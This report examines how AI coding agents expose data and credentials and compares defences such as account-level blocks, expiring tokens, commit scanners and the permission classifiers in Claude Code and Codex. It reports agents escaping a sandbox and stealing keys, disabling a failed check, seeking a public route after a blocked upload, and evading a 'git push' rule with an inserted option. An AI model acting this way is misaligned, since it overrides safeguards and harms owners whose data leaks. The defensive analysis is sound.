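An exposure that looks ordinary can cause serious harm. Demir and colleagues found a national energy provider's cloud credentials in the code of a web page. A public script contained credentials for a platform that holds assessments of schoolchildren who might pose a threat. A third set gave full access to the software that a country's major banks use. All three organisations revoked the credentials after the researchers contacted them.

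A few enormous losses can pull the average far above the typical loss. For future work, Shaffer and Voicu propose a log-normal distribution, in which most losses are moderate and a few are very large. Under this distribution, if the median loss were €100,000 and one loss in twenty exceeded €5 million, the average would be about €1.7 million, 17 times the median. They warn that even this distribution understates the most extreme losses.

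### Measurements and guesses

The 30-minute median, the 1% chance per opening and the amounts in euros are assumptions chosen to make the arithmetic clear. The evidence is stronger for some inputs than for others.

| Input | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Rate of contact | Many decoys, with large differences between addresses |
| Rate of abuse | A few kinds of decoy, with results that depend on the definition |
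| Initial delay | Mainly one experiment with 75 keys on GitHub |
| Share never abused | A rough estimate from the same experiment |
| Scans per day of one service | One decoy medical server |
| Openings per agent task | None |
| Effect of shared habits | Individual cases, but no rate |
| Harm per abuse | Past breaches, mostly famous ones |

Published models of how long a break-in takes also rely on guesses. McQueen, Boyer and colleagues (2005), in *Time-to-Compromise Model for Cyber Risk Reduction Estimation*, divide an attacker's work into three cases. An attacker who already has a program that exploits one of the system's flaws needs 8 hours on average, a figure McQueen and colleagues say they chose "somewhat arbitrarily". One who has to find or write such a program needs 5.8 days per attempt. If no known flaw works, the attacker waits for a new one, and the model uses a constant rate of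 one new flaw a month on average.

These times are measured from a point when an attacker is already working on a particular target. An agent's mistake often removes the need for that work, since a database without a login check needs no exploit. The owner's safety then depends on how long it takes someone to find the database. Eight hours would therefore be a dangerously optimistic estimate for the invented shop.

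The model by Shaffer and Voicu is closer because it estimates how often attacks succeed over time across a whole organisation, but it covers only catalogued software flaws. Shaffer and Voicu suggest adding configuration mistakes later as a separate source of risk, with its own rate and its own estimate of how well defences work.

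## What prevents these windows or shortens them?

The most dependable way to stop an agent from exposing something is to withhold the permissions it would need to do so. On AWS, an owner can block public access for every S3 bucket in an account and give the agent a login that can't lift the block. AWS will then reject the agent's attempts to make a bucket public, even if nobody is monitoring it.

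Buckets that are only private by default are less well protected, because an agent with an administrator's login can make one public in a couple of commands. Private defaults mainly guard against oversights, such as forgetting to protect something new.

Both measures affect only the account they are applied to. Most of the PixelLeak images were in employees' personal repositories, so banning public repositories from a company's own GitHub account would have prevented few of the leaks.

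Some providers don't offer these controls. Issue *#340* of the security newsletter tl;dr sec summarises Wiz's comparison of six smaller storage providers. None of them has an equivalent of AWS's block, and only Cloudflare, DigitalOcean and Nebius let an owner limit a key to reading or to particular buckets. Vultr has neither protection, and its buckets can be public.

### Supabase's new default

Browsers reach a Supabase database through its Data API, an interface that Supabase generates automatically. Until 2026, every new table in the standard part of the database gave all users of that interface, including visitors who had not logged in, permission to read, add, change and delete rows, so only row-level security could keep strangers out. Under the default Supabase introduced that year, the interface can't reach a new table until somebody runs a command, called a grant, that says who may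 use it.

Supabase (2026) explains that a person used to review each new table and turn on its protection, but agents and scripts now create tables that nobody reviews. The database enforces Supabase's new rule, so it also covers tables that agents create through code, which the older safeguard did not.

Owners could choose the new setting from 28 April. Supabase began making it the default for new projects on 30 May, over a few weeks, and scheduled it for all existing projects on 30 October.

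The change alters the database's default privileges, which apply only to tables created later, so existing tables keep their old permissions. Supabase could have withdrawn those permissions too, but apps that rely on them would have stopped working. A table that a developer forgot to protect in 2025 therefore stays open until the owner checks it, as Antipov also warns. The new default would not by itself close any of the 16,326 readable databases that UpGuard found.

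An agent can also undo the protection while fixing an error. When a grant is missing, the database's error message includes the exact command to add it. Supabase considers this an advantage because an agent can correct its own mistake. But if the failed request came from a visitor who had not logged in, the suggested command gives every visitor access to the table, and without row-level security they can read all of it. Supabase tells developers to add the grant, row-level security and the access rules together, but its sample message mentions only the grant, so an agent might add only that.

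Supabase's instructions for repairing an app that breaks after the change include a command that gives visitors full access to every table in the standard part of the database. The owner then has to withdraw access from the private tables.

Exposing a table now requires a written command, which a reviewer can find. Supabase's announcement gives no figures on how many exposures this should prevent. The change does not affect programs that connect to the database directly, so it would not have protected the invented shop, whose agent opened the database's port.

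### Credentials that expire

A program can use a cloud service without a permanent key. It can prove its identity to the provider, receive a token that works for a short time, and then request another. If an agent puts such a token in a public file, the token soon stops working even if nobody notices the leak.

The benefit of expiry depends on how soon the token expires. Assuming a six-minute delay before any abuse and that 30% of leaks are never abused, the risk formula gives a token with 15 minutes left a 13% chance of abuse. With an hour left, the chance is 50%, not far below the 70% for a permanent key. Expiry helps most with old leaks, since it would have disabled the years-old keys that Truffle Security found still working.

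In a recent intrusion at Hugging Face, according to tl;dr sec, an AI agent escaped from its sandbox, a restricted environment meant to contain it, and stole 136 credentials. One was a long-lived, reusable key for Tailscale, a private networking service, and the agent used it to add 181 machines to the company's network over four days. Avery Pennarun of Tailscale blames the key's long life and the agent's access to it, and recommends short-lived tokens. Tailscale has an interest in showing that its software was not at fault, but a token that expired within an hour would have been useless for most of those four days.

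An intruder may keep access even after a token expires. If they still control the machine, they may be able to request new tokens in its name. They can also use a token to create a permanent account before the token expires. In the AWS case of November 2025, the intruder gained full control in eight minutes.

### Checking a commit for secrets

A scanner can check each commit before Git saves it or before the hosting service accepts it. If the new text matches a known key format, the scanner rejects the commit. The secret then never becomes public, so there is no exposure window and no need to revoke the key.

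Unit 42 recommends scanning on commit because other protections miss some keys, though its parent company, Palo Alto Networks, sells a product that does this scanning. The effect of scanning is hard to measure because a blocked secret leaves no public trace. GitGuardian found 28.65 million new secrets in 2025, which either got past a scanner or were committed without one.

Scanners miss secrets that have no distinctive format, such as many passwords and, according to tl;dr sec, storage keys from Vultr and Lambda Labs. Scanners that read only text also miss secrets in screenshots. An agent that makes an old private repository public adds no commit, so a scanner that checks only new commits doesn't run.

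An agent may also skip the check. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an agent that tried to release software, failed a preliminary check, and tried again with an option that turned the check off. Git has a similar option to skip checks that run on the developer's computer, so a second check on the server is safer.

### Asking a person first

Coding agents can also ask for permission before they run a command, but Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission requests. Most of the requests are probably harmless, so the high approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless.

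Anthropic gave 1,053 paid professional testers a coding task. Partway through each session, one request showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only 13.6% refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than a shop owner with customer records at stake. Still, the decline suggests that repeated requests make people less attentive.

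People seem to look harder at bigger decisions. Users reject 39% of the plans Claude proposes for whole tasks. Some of those rejections may concern quality rather than safety, but the figure supports asking for approval rarely, and only for actions that matter. A request to make a storage bucket public is easier to notice when the user hasn't already answered dozens of other requests that day.

### How coding agents decide what needs permission

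Claude Code can now use a second AI model, called a classifier, in place of the person. This "auto mode" is the default on several of Anthropic's plans. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* sets out the order of decisions:

1. The program applies any rules that the user or company has written to allow a command, refuse it or ask a person.
2. It lets the agent read files and edit most files in the project without review.
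3. It sends everything else to the classifier, which allows or blocks the action.
4. If the classifier blocks an action, the agent looks for another way.

There are exceptions, such as extra protection for sensitive files. The program also sets aside rules so broad that they would let the agent run almost anything.

By default, the classifier blocks several actions that would open an exposure window, including granting access to a repository, opening a tunnel from a private service to the internet, and changing a setting so that a software release publishes more than before. It also blocks moving content from a private repository to any public place, which is what agents did in PixelLeak. Anthropic's list doesn't specifically mention opening a firewall port or turning off row-level security, but broader entries, such as changing shared infrastructure, may cover them.

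A user can override most of these blocks by asking for the exact action. "Clean up the repo" isn't specific enough to authorise erasing its history, but an instruction that names the command is. Anthropic doesn't extend this override to sending private data outside the trusted environment, which the classifier should refuse even if the user asks for it. To send the data anyway, the user would have to leave auto mode or run the command personally.

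By default, OpenAI's Codex runs in a sandbox with no network access and can usually change only the files in its current workspace, according to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*. To go further, it asks either the user or a reviewer agent. OpenAI's *Auto-review* explains that this reviewer sees only requests to cross the sandbox's boundary. If the user has already allowed a kind of command, or widened the sandbox, the agent proceeds without review.

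Restricting which network addresses an agent can reach gives only limited protection. OpenAI lets its own agents reach expected addresses and requires approval for unfamiliar ones. But GitHub is an expected address for almost any programmer, and it hosts private and public repositories at the same address. Stopping a leak like PixelLeak therefore requires checking what the agent does on GitHub.

Written instructions cannot replace these controls. Anthropic notes that instructions influence what Claude tries to do, while the program enforces the permission rules. Even an enforced rule may be too narrow. If a company requires approval for commands that begin with "git push", an agent can upload code without asking by putting an option between the two words.

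### Can publishing be reversed?

Both companies treat making private data public as serious, and neither judges it only by whether someone can restore the setting. Anthropic graded the harm in real sessions from 0 to 10. Its example of a 10, meaning company-wide and irreversible harm, was leaking a company's entire source code. Deleting rows from a live database was a 7. The classifier also blocks actions "aimed outside your environment" as a separate category, so an action can be unacceptable even if the agent could change the setting back.

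*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) similarly says that OpenAI's reviewer should block "serious or hard-to-reverse harm", including exposing secrets and weakening security settings. However, OpenAI's documentation refers to "broad or persistent" weakening of security. Opening a port to the whole internet is broad, even for a minute, but turning off row-level security on one table for a five-minute test may seem neither broad nor persistent. A stranger could still copy the whole table in that time.

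A rule that considers only whether a setting can be changed back would make mistakes in both directions, as these invented cases show.

| Action | Can the agent restore the earlier state? | What could an outsider gain? |
|---|---|---|
| Make a bucket of customer invoices public | Yes | Copies of the invoices |
| Turn off a database's login check for five minutes | Yes | Copied records or a new account |
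| Make a bucket of advertised product pictures public | Yes | Nothing secret |
| Delete a temporary file that has no backup | No | Nothing |

The rule would allow the first three actions and block only the fourth, which is probably harmless. A better rule would depend on who gains access and what they could copy, plant or spend before that access ends.

To apply that rule, a reviewer has to know what the agent is exposing. Claude Code's classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the results of those commands. If the agent makes a bucket called "assets" public, the classifier may have no information showing that the bucket holds invoices. Anthropic also says the classifier treats a repository as private unless the text it reads shows otherwise, and that text never includes the output of a command that checks the repository's visibility.

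Anthropic hides these results because web pages and files can contain text written to manipulate an AI model. Codex's reviewer sees the results and can look up missing facts, though OpenAI says it rarely looks anything up. The reviewer can therefore learn more about what the agent is about to expose, but hostile text can also reach it more easily.

### How many dangerous actions get through?

In the test with paid testers, Claude Code's classifier blocked 89% of the dangerous commands, while the testers blocked 13.6%. The classifier blocked 800 of these commands that a tester had approved, and allowed only six that a tester had refused. Anthropic was testing its own product, but the gap is too large for small flaws in the study to explain.

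The classifier did less well on real mistakes. An earlier version missed 17% of the 52 cases Anthropic collected in which an agent had gone further than its user wanted. With so few cases, the true rate could be from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly classed the action as one the user had agreed to. A request for screenshots could cause the same error, because a user who wants reviewers to see a picture has not agreed to make it public.

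Trębacz and colleagues report that OpenAI's reviewer caught 90.3% of a set of invented cases involving unintended data transfers, weakened security and irreversible operations. This rate isn't directly comparable with Anthropic's 83%, since invented cases may be easier to spot than real ones.

Even an imperfect check can make abuse much rarer. For the invented company whose agents create five openings a day, a check that missed 17% of them would lengthen the average time between abuses from 20 days to about four months. But the misses may not be spread evenly. If the classifier accepts one agent's way of publishing screenshots, it will probably accept the same method from every other agent.

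### Quarantine after a leak

When a key becomes public, the provider may quarantine it before the owner knows about the exposure. After GitHub reports an exposed AWS key, AWS restricts what the key's user can do, including starting servers and managing accounts.

In Unit 42's experiment, the AWS quarantine came just under four minutes before the intruder's first request, early enough to have prevented the mining if the researchers had left it in place. In Codatus's case, though, outsiders had begun trying the keys long before AWS quarantined them.

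Unit 42 also judged that the intruder had probably found keys that AWS had not detected, mainly because of the number of other machines mining for the same operation, probably on victims' accounts. This evidence is indirect because Unit 42 couldn't see how the intruder had entered those accounts. The keys might have leaked on a site that GitHub doesn't scan, or the intruder might have got in without a leaked key.

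Automatic revocation would protect the owner better than quarantine, but it would also stop any of the owner's programs that use the key. AWS leaves revocation to owners, many of whom never do it.

Supabase's Security Advisor, which checks projects for weaknesses, flags exposed tables and shows the owner how to fix them. It doesn't close them, because an app may need a table to be public. Quarantine works only for credentials, not for copied records or screenshots.

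### What stricter rules cost

Anthropic's classifier works in two stages. A fast filter blocks anything doubtful, and a slower stage then reconsiders what the filter blocked. Anthropic measured the results with and without the second stage, so a strict check can be compared with a more lenient one.

| | Ordinary actions wrongly blocked | Real overreaching actions missed |
|---|---|---|
| Fast filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% |
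| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% |

The fast filter alone would needlessly block about 85 of every 1,000 ordinary actions an agent took, compared with four when both stages are used. Anthropic chose to use both stages, although together they miss more than twice as many of the actions that should be blocked.

That may still be the safer choice, because people switch off checks that annoy them. Trębacz and colleagues found that a sizeable minority of Codex users at OpenAI had allowed every command beginning with "python", which lets an agent run almost any program. They also found a settings file that always allowed Codex to start another copy of itself with safeguards off. Anthropic reported in August that a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions began with permission checks bypassed.

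If a strict check catches every dangerous action but 25% of users turn it off, it catches 75% overall. A more lenient check that catches 83% when it is on would catch 79% overall if only 5% of users turned it off. The percentages of users are invented, but a company that measures only how well a check works when it is on could easily choose the worse one.

A blocked agent may look for a workaround. In one case at Anthropic, Claude failed to upload a report to an internal drive, so it tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site. The classifier blocked the second attempt, and Claude Code asked the user what to do. OpenAI tells its agent not to seek the same result another way after a refusal, and Codex ends the agent's turn after three refusals in a row. At OpenAI, the agent found an acceptable alternative in more than half of the cases.

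It can do that only if an acceptable alternative exists, and in PixelLeak the obvious one was missing. On 1 September, four weeks before Glow published its findings, GitHub (2026) announced that version 2.99.0 of its command-line tool can attach images to pull requests. An agent can now add a screenshot with the same command that opens the pull request, so it no longer needs a public repository to hold the picture.

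The new command removes the original cause of PixelLeak, but not for everyone. Developers have to update the tool, and the command doesn't work with GitHub Enterprise Server, the version of GitHub that companies run on their own machines. GitHub also lists only two types of login token that work with the command, and neither is the type that an owner can limit to particular repositories. An agent restricted with that type of token may therefore still have no safe way to share a screenshot.

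It isn't known whether fewer images have leaked since the release. Agents may still be using skills that they or colleagues' agents wrote before September, with instructions to put screenshots in a public repository. Glow advises companies to control these shared files, because an agent that follows an old one will keep publishing screenshots even though it no longer has to.
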